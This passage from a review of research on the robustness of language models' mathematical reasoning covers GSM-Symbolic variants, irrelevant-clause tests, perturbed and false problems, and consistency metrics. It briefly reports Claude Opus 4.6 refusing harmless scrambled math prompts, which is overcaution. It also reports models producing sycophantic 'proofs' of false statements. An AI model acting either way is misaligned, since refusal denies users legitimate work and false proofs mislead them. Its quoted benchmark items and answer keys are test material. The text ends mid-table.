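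The width of the spread is therefore no evidence against reasoning beyond the fact that the models got some variants wrong. But nearly all the models ran with greedy decoding, so their answers changed because the question had changed, not by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue in the revised version of their paper that someone who understands a question should get every version of it right, and that treating each answer as a coin toss ignores this.

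Ivanova and colleagues object that this doesn't allow for arithmetic slips, which people also make. When they gave two of the models plain addition problems, accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. But their objection doesn't apply to the variants that changed only the names, because the arithmetic in those is the same. Those variants are better evidence that some models were sensitive to details that shouldn't matter.

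The Apple team also tested harder versions of the questions, made by adding clauses. In a problem about the cost of a phone call, for instance, they added another price change and then a discount. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82% to 65% with one added clause and 45% with two, while o1-preview's stayed above 92%. Scores also varied more between sets, which the team took as a sign that pattern-matching was getting harder. Ivanova and colleagues answer that scores naturally vary more as accuracy approaches 50%. That explains some of the growth, but Phi-3.5-mini's standard deviation with two added clauses was 6.3 points, and independent answers to 100 questions can't give more than 5. Either the answers weren't independent or the sets had fewer than 100 questions.

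### Is the drop real?

The comparison depends on a single score on the 100 original questions, however many variants a team generates. At 80% accuracy, that score has a standard error of 4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they tested the drops, and found that nearly all the drops they tested were significant. Ivanova and colleagues accounted for the score's uncertainty and found a significant difference for only four of the 25 models. Of those four, Gemma-7B, Phi-2 and an early Mistral model did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8B did better.

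They also looked for a general trend, using one model from each of seven families because related models tend to behave alike. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. This is weak evidence of a real drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues now accept that their results aren't significant under these assumptions, which they still dispute.

Two of the four significant results may come from a copying error. In the Apple team's results, Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests, have the same average variant score, 25.6%, and the same standard deviation, even though their scores on the original questions are 17 points apart. The two versions of Llama3-8B also have the same variant score. If these figures belong to the instruction-tuned versions, they can't be used to judge the other two models.

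Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again. They analysed the results with a regression that allows some templates to be harder than others:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_t.$$

$V$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and $u_t$ is the adjustment for template $t$. $\beta_1$ measures the effect of being a variant. This compares each original with its own 50 variants, much like the paired comparisons described earlier. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled whole templates 2,000 times, because variants of one template aren't independent.

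| Model | Originals, Mirzadeh and colleagues | Variants, Mirzadeh and colleagues | Originals, Długosz and colleagues | Variants, Długosz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 60.0% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 50.0% | 25.6% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.0% | 74.6% | 55.0% | 47.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 87.0% | 79.4% |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 87.6% |
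| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | not tested | not tested |

In the new runs, Gemma-7B's large drop disappeared and Llama3-8B's gain became a loss, which is consistent with a copying error. But other scores also differed between the two studies, some by more than 20 points. Długosz and colleagues suspect that changes in the model files or small differences in the prompts caused these differences.

Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant drop. Twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average even if no model had a real drop. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

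The other 19 models may also have had real drops, because a true drop of 5 points is hard to detect for a single model when the starting score comes from 100 questions. Scores fell for 19 of all 20 models, and the average drop across the 20 was 5.3 points. If the models' results were independent, so many declines would almost never happen by chance. But the models all answered the same 100 original questions, and if those were a little easier than the variants, nearly every model would do worse on the variants.

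### The variants have larger numbers

The original questions were easier in at least one respect. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the toys template, the only one printed in the paper, can't produce the question it came from. The template requires a total between 100 and 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, but the original question used smaller numbers: a total of 62, with 14 bouncy balls.

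Długosz and colleagues then checked the whole dataset. For each question, they added up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n.$$

Each extra digit in a number adds about 1 to the total. The original toys question has a $\gamma$ of 5.1, and Valeria's version has 7.4. Across all the questions, the numbers were clearly larger in the variants than in the originals. The share of numbers below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets.

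Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and dismissed this possibility. They extracted the equations from Gemma2-9B-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Because a solution with three or four equations has several chances to go wrong, that 0.6-point difference would lower accuracy by about two points. This model's total drop in the 2026 runs was only 3.4 points.

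The effect of larger numbers differs between models. Ivanova and colleagues used their addition tests to estimate how often two models would get all the arithmetic in the toys question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's number ranges and 86.6% with more realistic ones. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's reported 5.9-point drop on the whole test. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. Because these estimates cover a single template, they show only that larger numbers could explain the drop in some models.

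When Długosz and colleagues added $\gamma$ to their regression, the variant effect was no longer significant for four of the eight affected models. It remained significant for Phi-2, Gemma-2-9B, Llama3-8B and Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics.

### What counts as a failure of reasoning?

To find out what else was going wrong, Długosz and colleagues changed the eight worked examples in the prompt. One version reworded the solutions, and another set them out under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". Two more had the model write Python code, so that the computer did the arithmetic.

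Phi-2 still did significantly worse on the variants with both written formats, but not when it wrote code. This suggests it usually set the problem up correctly and then miscalculated. Gemma-2B's drop persisted with the reworded solutions but not with the headings, possibly because the headings made it easier to match each number to what it referred to. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B had a significant drop only with the original prompt, and larger numbers didn't explain that drop. The only explanation the researchers could find for these two was that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

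The researchers acknowledge that those diagnoses are tentative. A new prompt can cause new problems. With the reworded solutions, Llama3-8B often returned nothing, and its score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21%. Some of Phi-2's mistakes were also not arithmetical. In a question about hiring a car from 3 p.m. to 9 p.m., it doubled the price for every hour and was still doing so at the forty-sixth hour.

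Sometimes a single answer contains both kinds of mistake. Mistral-7B-Instruct added Valeria's 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total of 238 from this, got −80, and wrote that the problem contained an error. Correct addition would have given −90, which is also negative, so the model would presumably have written the same thing.

Ivanova and colleagues argue that turning the text into a series of operations requires reasoning, while carrying out those operations is mechanical. Długosz and colleagues exclude arithmetic errors, and Mirzadeh and colleagues meant to do the same when they chose their number ranges. By their own standard, any part of the drop caused by larger numbers is not evidence about reasoning.

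Whether to count arithmetic errors as reasoning failures depends on the claim being tested. If reasoning means reaching an answer by valid steps, a wrong addition is an invalid step, and people who rely on the answer won't care which kind of step failed. Separating out arithmetic errors makes more sense when testing the claim that models only match patterns, since people who understand a problem also make slips in long sums.

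### Five small kiwis

The largest drops came from a separate experiment called GSM-NoOp, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

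Phi-3-mini scored 85% on the original questions and 18% with the added clauses, a drop that is the source of the widely quoted figure of 65%. GPT-4o fell from 95% to 63%, and o1-preview from 96% to 77%. Ivanova and colleagues found the drops statistically significant for all 25 models and thought them the paper's most interesting results. The models shown generally didn't improve much when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause.

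Some of the printed mistakes are clear-cut. One question gives today's prices for school supplies, mentions that they were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off. A more ambiguous question asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. Both o1 models left out the donated items, which the answer key counts as wrong, but a person might also wonder why the question mentions the donation. Apple never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so outsiders can't count how many are clear and how many are ambiguous.

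### Was the extra information really irrelevant?

A 2026 replication built a new version of the test to answer this. Claude Opus 4.6 added a clause to each of 1,000 variants, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and approved only 117. One rejected clause said that officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which could change his points total. An approved clause offered a discount on purchases larger than the one in the question.

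With all 945 clauses, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o fell about as much as scores did in the original study. With only the 117 approved clauses, they fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. The difference came from the choice of clauses. GPT-4o's result is the best evidence of this, because newer training can't explain why a 2024 model no longer failed.

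The sample is small but large enough to support this conclusion. With two extra failures in 117 questions, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, but not as high as GPT-4o's original drop of 32 points. Claude Opus also judged the clauses and approved about 340 of them (36%). The drops on those were also indistinguishable from zero.

Using a language model as the judge is a bigger weakness. GPT-5.5 may be more likely to call a clause ambiguous if language models tend to use it, and the filter would then remove the questions most useful for the test. The two judges often disagreed, with an agreement score of only 0.32 out of 1. The replication also used new clauses, so it can't show how many of Apple's were ambiguous.

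In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) instead had a person choose from three clauses that Claude Opus 4.7 proposed for each template. The person picked one that was tempting but didn't affect the answer. For comparison, the researchers wrote neutral clauses of the same length with the same numbers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, still lost accuracy, and lost more with the tempting clauses than with the neutral ones. It used the irrelevant number in its working in 720 wrong answers across 37 templates.

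They also looked inside the model, which processes text in 80 successive layers. They took questions that it got right with the neutral clause and wrong with the tempting one, and copied its internal state from the first version into the second. Copying at layers up to about 22 restored the model's confidence in its answer to the neutral version's level, but by layer 36 copying had almost no effect. They associate the layers in between with choosing which operations to perform, based on other experiments. Doubling the output of 134 components in those layers corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for randomly chosen components elsewhere.

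This is good evidence that the model planned the wrong calculation rather than made an arithmetic error. It can't show whether the plan was unreasonable, because the number would also appear in the plan if there were good reasons to use it. Whether the plan was unreasonable still depends on the judgment of the person who chose the clauses. A better test would be to have a panel of people solve the questions without seeing the answer key, but none of these studies did this.

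Some models are also more susceptible than others. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant sentences to problems based on the same 100 questions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell below 80% of its normal level, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed close to normal.

### Newer models

By 2025, changes of wording barely affected the best models' scores. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tested 34 models on 130 competition problems and four rewritten versions of each, which changed the names, setting and variable letters but kept every number. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, a change equal to one of the 130 original problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 0.2 points. Most of the open models lost accuracy, and one with 1.5 billion parameters lost 11.5 points. Larger numbers can't explain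 that loss, so some small models were sensitive to wording. The researchers chose this kind of rewriting partly because strong models had done worst on it in a pilot, so the average loss may be slightly exaggerated.

Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model, on 1,000 variants from the Apple team and their originals. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the variants. It got 18 questions right only in the original and five right only in the variant.

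Writing code didn't reduce Haiku 4.5's drop in score. The drop was 1.7 points when the model wrote a single program and 1.4 when it wrote and ran code step by step, though the differences between the methods weren't significant. For Phi-2, having a computer do the arithmetic had removed most of the drop. Haiku 4.5 could already do the arithmetic, so its remaining mistakes must mostly have had other causes.

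Some of the answers marked wrong were probably right. One template describes a flower bed 111 feet long, with plants a foot wide and gaps of 1.5 feet between them. Pat already has 17 plants and buys the rest at $6 each. All three methods answered about $162 every time, but the answer key gives $342. Each plant and its gap take up 2.5 feet, so the bed holds about 44 plants, and Pat needs to buy 27 for $162. The key's figure is correct only if the plants have no width. Kutakh treats this as a failure of understanding but suggests testing such questions on people. It is more likely that the key is wrong, or at best that the question is ambiguous.

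A mistake in a template affects all 50 of its variants. A random sample of 1,000 variants would include about ten from the flower bed template, and Haiku 4.5 got only 34 variants wrong in total, so this template alone could account for nearly a third of its errors. It probably contributes little to the 1.3-point drop, though, because the model is also marked wrong on the original question.

Kutakh also points out that Apple published the variants before Haiku 4.5's training cutoff, so the model may have seen them. Anyone repeating the test should generate new variants, drawing the numbers from ranges that include the original values.

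Many small open models from 2024 lost a few points when the names and numbers changed, partly because the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. A few seem to have depended on familiar wording or patterns. GPT-4o lost almost nothing, so even the original results gave little support to the claim that made the paper famous, that language models in general can't reason. Irrelevant clauses misled some of the 2024 models, but nobody can say how often without the original questions.

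New names and numbers in a school problem are no longer much of a difficulty for the models of 2026. Even Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than today's leading models, lost only 1.3 points of accuracy. This is good evidence that such models have learned general methods for school arithmetic and don't depend on the exact questions in GSM8K. It is much weaker evidence that they can solve problems that need an unfamiliar method.

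## What do larger changes to a problem reveal?

Changing the names and numbers in a question leaves the method for solving it intact. Researchers have also made larger changes, such as editing a condition so that the old method fails, asking for a different quantity, scrambling the text, redefining the plus sign, and asking for proofs of false statements. These tests come closer to showing how a model handles unfamiliar problems, but their results are harder to interpret because the changed problem may simply be more difficult.

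### Memory or difficulty?

Suppose a model scores 90% on the original problems and 75% on the variants. Some of its original points may come from remembered answers that are no use on the variants. Call these $m$ points. The variants may also be harder, so that even a model that had never seen the originals would lose $d$ points. Then

$$\text{drop} = m + d,$$

and the two scores give only the sum. The 15-point drop could be all memory, all difficulty or any mixture.

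To estimate $d$, a tester can have people solve both versions, as the GSM1k team did with its matched test. A tester can also make the same kind of change to problems published after the model's training ended. The model can't have memorized those problems, so any drop in its score comes from the added difficulty. A third option is to write new problems that are as hard as the variants but have no well-known original. If the model scores 75% on those too, the variants' resemblance to well-known problems isn't lowering its score.

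A model that wrongly answers a changed problem with the original problem's answer has probably relied on the original or misread the change. Checking for the original answer misses models that remember a method instead of an answer, and small answers such as 2 or 5 will sometimes match by chance.

### New constants in competition problems

The Putnam is a yearly mathematics contest for university students in North America. A 2011 problem defines a "growing spiral", a kind of path through points with whole-number coordinates, and asks how many points with coordinates from 0 to 2011 can't be the end of one. The answer is 10,053. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) includes a variation that changes 2011 to 4680, which makes the answer 23,398. For coordinates from 0 to $n$, the count is $5n-2$, so a solver who has the argument needs almost no extra work for the larger number.

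The team wrote programs that vary 100 Putnam problems in this way. They changed constants as well as letters in 37 problems, but only letters and wording in the other 63, so harder arithmetic can't explain a drop on those 63. All 19 models they tested did worse on the variations. The size of the drop is uncertain for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1-preview, because the abstract gives its loss as 46.8% of its original score but the results section gives 17%.

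Gulati and colleagues deliberately trained a model on original problems to see what contamination would look like. Its score rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variations. Since 63 variations keep the original answer, the model must have learned the answers to about ten or more problems but failed to give them once the letters and wording changed. Memorisation can therefore produce a large gap between the two scores. But this model already had an 11-point gap before the extra training, and the experiment can't show what caused it.

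RV-Bench, introduced in *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea to easier material. The researchers turned 115 MATH problems and 115 exercises from the coding website LeetCode into programs and generated five variants of each. They controlled the size of the numbers by hand and found no significant increase in calculation errors. DeepSeek-R1 solved all 115 MATH originals but only 92.5% of the variants. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 97.4% to 92.5%.

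Seven problems account for at least 28 of DeepSeek-R1's 43 wrong answers. On each, it solved the original but at most one of the five variants. This could happen if the model had memorised the originals, but also if the program that calculates the variants' answers had a mistake or the grader rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. The grading problem is a real risk here because Hong and colleagues compared answers as exact text. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini also had seven such problems each. If the same seven problems were involved each time, faulty variants would be a more plausible explanation than all four models having memorised the same originals.

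The LeetCode results are also evidence against memory as the main cause. The team chose coding exercises because rewriting them as mathematics gives questions that models are unlikely to have seen. Yet o3-mini lost 5 points on these questions and DeepSeek-R1 lost 8, about as much as they lost on MATH.

### Small edits that defeat the old method

In one MATH problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changed the problem so that the three present in a set order, with the first sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now also be in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that all three must sit together and answered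 1/12.

Twelve PhD students made such edits to 279 of the hardest MATH problems. For each problem they also wrote a simple variant, which the original method still solves.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

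The two strongest models lost little or nothing on the simple variants, which fits the findings on new names and numbers in school problems. They lost 14 to 16 points on the hard variants, but the students were told to write problems that need harder skills, so some of that drop is by design.

Huang and colleagues therefore examined the mistakes, concentrating on problems where the model had solved an easier version. From a sample of 20 errors, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's failures and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. The o1-mini result, 8 out of 20, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%. In one example, the original problem asks for all integers that satisfy an equation, while the variant changes the equation and asks for the smallest. In five of 20 attempts at the variant, o1-mini listed all the solutions it had found instead of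 picking the smallest. Exact repeats of the original answer were less common, making up less than a tenth of the errors on hard variants for 15 of the 18 models.

One older model, MetaMath-13B, does show plain memorisation. The team used problems from both the training and test parts of MATH. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the original training problems but only 7% of their simple variants, while on the test part it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple variants. If the simple variants were just harder, its score should have fallen on both parts. o1-mini's score on hard variants fell by about the same amount for training problems (15 points) as for test problems (17 points), so there is no sign that the drop depended on which part a problem came from.

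The team also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This corrected 24–40% of the large commercial models' errors on hard variants, but it also created new errors, equal in number to 18–40% of the old ones. Some models evidently applied the solution they had read without checking that it still worked. Some of the corrections and new errors may also be ordinary variation between runs. Given the same prompt 20 times, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the seating problem only 10 times.

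### Exchanging the answer and a given number

In the earlier question about two schools, Ali's class has room for 120 students and the schools hold 150 in total. The question can be reversed to give the total of 150 and ask how many students Ali's class can hold. The original takes a few steps of arithmetic, while the reversed question needs an equation, $x + 2(x/8) = 150$, which gives $x = 120$.

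*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the reversal of problems. Its program hides a number in a problem and supplies the original answer. Gemini 3 Flash then rewrites the problem to ask for the hidden number and tries to solve the new version. The program keeps the new version only if Gemini finds the right number.

The team ran 20 open models ten times per question on six benchmarks, and reversal lowered some scores and raised others. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 40.0% to 31.8% on AIME 2024 but rose from 62.2% to 64.5% on MATH-500. Gemma 3 27B's score rose from 16.4% to 43.6% on AIME 2025. Gains that large suggest that many reversed AIME problems are much easier than the originals. The filter may be one reason, since it removes every reversed problem that Gemini 3 Flash can't solve but wasn't applied to the originals.

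Changing a problem can make it harder or easier, so the wrong answers are more informative here than the overall scores. On reversed problems, models repeated the original answer in 2.9% of attempts for MATH-500 and 0.4% for AIME 2025. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because models have had more exposure to MATH-500, the older benchmark. Chance could also contribute, because many MATH answers are small numbers, which a wrong answer is more likely to match by coincidence, while AIME answers run up to 999. In one case, a model calculated the correct answer, −1, but then reasoned that a number of feet can't be negative and changed its answer to 20, the answer to the original problem.

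These rates are low, so repeated answers explain only a small part of the failures. The prompt can also cause repeated answers. When the team added a second question to the original GSM8K text instead of rewriting it, the rate rose from 1.4% to 5.7%, probably because some models answered the first question. Models from the same family tended to fail on the same reversed problems, which could mean that they share memorised material or merely strengths and weaknesses.

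### The same problem in scrambled text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics or the answers. In one scramble, every second line runs backwards, so "for which there exists" becomes "stsixe ereht hcihw rof". Others insert "not not" before words, mix two problems together word by word, or write the text up and down the columns of a grid. In most cases the prompt explains the rule, and a person could undo the scramble with pen and paper.

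GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts. The researchers suspect that its safety training or filters mistook them for attempts to trick the model. Refusals are weak evidence about mathematical ability. Among open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 47% on average and Nemotron-7B lost 53%.

The main alternative explanation is that models struggle to unscramble the text, not to solve the problem. They process text in tokens instead of letters, so rearranged letters are especially hard for them. On AIME 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along rows and 65% when it ran up and down columns. The problems were identical, so their mathematical difficulty can't explain the gap. Some weaker models may also have run out of tokens. On one scramble, Nemotron-7B scored 0%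 and wrote an average of 27,000 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000.

To test models without the unscrambling step, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last. Every open model did worse on that problem than when it was given alone. Lengthy work on earlier problems can therefore lower a score even when the text isn't scrambled.

High scores on scrambled problems also call for some caution, because a model that recognises a problem after decoding a few words might remember the rest. Both contests were public well before GPT-5.4 came out, and scrambling the problems doesn't change their answers. Scrambling a contest held after the model's training would rule out this kind of recall.

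### Different rules of arithmetic

If the symbol + means "multiply", then 123 + 10 is 1,230 instead of 133. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested models on nine altered rules of this kind. Others reverse the digits of every number or add a constant to each result. The prompt either states the rule or gives examples from which the model must infer it.

GPT-5 scored 83.7% when the prompt stated the rule without examples, and 87.7% when it gave 512 examples without stating the rule. Qwen2.5 72B, an older open model, scored 81.7% with the rule and 51.3% with the examples. A model that ignored the new rules would still score about 20%, because some answers are the same in ordinary arithmetic.

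Another experiment nearly isolates the effect of prior knowledge. The team replaced the usual symbols with meaningless letters, as in "5 A 4", and let the models infer what the letters meant. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 99.6%. When familiar symbols had swapped meanings, it scored 44.5%. The two tasks require almost the same inference and calculation, so $d$ should be small, and most of the gap must come from the symbols' usual meanings.

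Other failures had different causes. Qwen2.5 72B got only 43.6% of the questions about unfamiliar number bases right even with the rule and 512 examples in the prompt, so it had trouble carrying out the conversion. When the prompt gave only one example, several rules could fit it, and counting answers that followed another valid rule would have raised GPT-5's score by 59 points. This ambiguity had almost disappeared by 16 examples.

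Falling back on ordinary arithmetic is also different from memorising a test, since a model could do it because it has learned very thoroughly what + means. People might make the same slips, but O'Brien and colleagues had no human scores for comparison.

### False and unsolvable problems

In one 2025 contest problem, the solver can join the six given corners of a hexagon in any order and must find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas. The difference is 44, but in *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked models to show that it is 40.

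The benchmark has 501 false statements based on 2025 competition problems. GPT-5 mini drafted them, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist refined them and discarded those that were meaningless or too easy to recognise as false. GPT-5 produced a supposed proof for 28.5% of the statements, Gemini 3 Pro for 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.1%. A language model judged the responses, using a method that agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 240.

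A model might accept a false statement because the underlying problem is too hard for it. Petrov and colleagues checked this by splitting the proof problems according to whether the model could solve the original, true version. GPT-5 accepted 47% of the false statements when it had failed on the original and 21% when it had solved it. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 55% and 32%, respectively. Difficulty therefore matters a great deal, but both models also "proved" false versions of problems they could solve.

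The researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that the model defers to the user's mistaken belief. As evidence, they asked Qwen3-4B to prove the opposite of each false statement, and it tried to do so 97.7% of the time. This shows that the small model argues for whichever side the prompt asks for, but not that it knew which side was true. The wording of the task matters, because telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement first lowered its sycophancy rate by 34 points. A student who reads "show that" on an exam would also assume that the statement is true.

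MathArena has since applied this approach to research mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes MathArena's BrokenArXiv test, in which models are asked to prove false statements drawn from recent papers. A model gets no points for claiming to prove the statement and three for pointing out that it is false.

Some problems have no definite answer. The question about the two schools would be one of them if it didn't give the size of Ali's class. For their benchmark *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 99 much more advanced cases from submissions they rejected for contradictions, missing assumptions or the lack of a unique answer. A model gets the point if it identifies the flaw. GLM-5, an open model, did best with 49.5%, ahead of GPT-5 (43.1%), Gemini 3 Pro (41.4%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (26.6%). The order was very different on the benchmark's hard but solvable problems, where Gemini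 3 Pro led with 30.4% and GLM-5 got 9.6%.

These problems have no sound versions for comparison, so the scores are hard to interpret. A model that called every problem flawed would get 100%. It would fail the solvable problems, but so would a model that tried to answer them and got them wrong. Son and colleagues could tell these models apart by repairing the 99 flawed problems and counting how often models still call them flawed. A model also loses the point if it silently corrects an obvious slip and answers the intended question, although many users would want it to do that.

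### Results for the strongest models

None of these eight studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. The most recent results are for the scrambled AIME problems, where the drop has nearly disappeared for GPT-5.4 and is small for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude Opus 4.6's refusals remain a problem. False and unsolvable problems still caused frequent failures in the strongest models tested on them, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but both models date from 2025. GPT-5 is also the most recent leading model with a score on altered arithmetic.

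The evidence on the other changes is older or covers weaker models. *Putnam-AXIOM*, RV-Bench and *MATH-Perturb* tested no models newer than early 2025, and *REVERSEMATH* tested only open models. It is therefore unknown whether the leading models of 2026 still lose points when a small edit makes the familiar method fail, which is the most relevant question for judging how well they cope with new problems.

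| Kind of change | What a failure suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| New constants or letters | Memory of the original problem | Harder arithmetic, faulty variants, strict grading |
| Edit that defeats the old method | Use of a familiar method without checking that it applies | A harder problem |
| Answer and given number exchanged | Dependence on the usual direction of solution, or on a remembered answer | Changed difficulty, an unclear rewrite |
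| Scrambled text | Dependence on normal presentation | Trouble with individual letters, token limits, refusals |
| Altered arithmetic | Difficulty setting aside learned meanings | Several rules that fit the examples, hard conversions |
| False statement to prove | Acceptance of a claim without checking it | A hard original, a prompt that implies the claim is true |
| Problem with no definite answer | Failure to notice a flaw | A reasonable guess at the intended question |

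## How should consistency across versions of a problem be measured and reported?

Suppose a model correctly answers four of five versions of a question. It scores 80% if the tester averages over the versions, and 0% if the tester requires all five to be right. Researchers use both rules, and some of the most alarming reports about fragile reasoning come from comparing a score under one rule with a score under the other.

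### Four measures from one table

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ questions, each with an original version and $V$ variants, and a model answers every version several times. Let $p_{iv}$ be the probability that the model answers version $v$ of question $i$ correctly, where $v=0$ is the original. A tester estimates $p_{iv}$ by the share of runs that were correct. For example, an invented benchmark with five questions and three rewordings of each has $N=5$ and $V=3$.

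| Question | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Average of rewordings | Chance that all three are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% | 60% | 32.5% |

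The average variant score is the mean over all the variants, here 60%:

$$\text{average variant score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} p_{iv}.$$

The all-variants score gives credit for a question only if every variant is right. If the tester grades one run per variant, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances:

$$\text{all-variants score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\prod_{v=1}^{V} p_{iv}.$$

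For question 3 the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, and the mean over the five questions is 32.5%.

The spread within a question measures how much the model's chance of success depends on the version. For each question, take the variance of the $p_{iv}$ over the variants, dividing by $V-1$. Then average over the questions and take the square root. Only questions 2 and 4 contribute here, and the result is 29 points. With real data, part of the observed variance is run noise. If $\hat p_{iv}$ is the share of $R$ runs that were right and $\bar p_i$ is its mean over the variants, this formula subtracts the noise:

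$$\text{spread}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{V-1}\sum_{v=1}^{V}(\hat p_{iv}-\bar p_i)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\frac{\hat p_{iv}(1-\hat p_{iv})}{R-1}\right].$$

The formula needs at least two runs per variant.

The conditional inconsistency rate (CIR) starts from the questions that the model gets right in their original form. It is the share of those for which at least one equivalent rewording gets a wrong answer. With one run per version, a tester just counts. With chances instead of single answers,

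$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\sum_i p_{i0}\left(1-\prod_{v} p_{iv}\right)}{\sum_i p_{i0}},$$

which is 1.94 / 3.5 = 55% in the example.

Questions 2 and 3 show why one measure isn't enough. The model always fails one rewording of question 2, so the wording matters. On question 3 it is right half the time whatever the wording, so the spread is zero, but the question still lowers the all-variants score and raises the CIR. To see how much of the CIR is due to chance, the tester can recalculate it with three reruns of the original in place of the three rewordings. That gives 12.5%, so most of the 55% comes from the wording.

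### Why all-variants scores fall so fast

In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) turned questions from AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 into templates and generated up to five variants of each question. For example, one original question was to find the area defined by $||x|-1|+||y|-1| \le 1$, and the template replaces each 1 with a variable. The researchers ran the smaller models 16 times per question.

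Light-R1-7B-DS, a small open model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 78.6% on the original AMC questions and 54.9% when a question counted only if the model answered every variant correctly. Yao and colleagues describe this 23.7-point difference as a 30% drop and recommend the all-variants score as the main measure. But the model's average score across variants was 75.8%, only 2.8 points below its original accuracy. The other 20.9 points came from requiring every variant to be correct instead of averaging across them.

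An all-variants score falls below the average even if the variants are no harder than the original, because the model has more chances to slip. If a model has a 75.8% chance on each of five variants, and its successes are independent, it gets all five right only

$$0.758^5 \approx 0.25$$

of the time. The last column of this table applies the same calculation to some of the other models tested on the AMC questions.

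| Model | Original accuracy | Average variant score | All-variants score | All-variants score if answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
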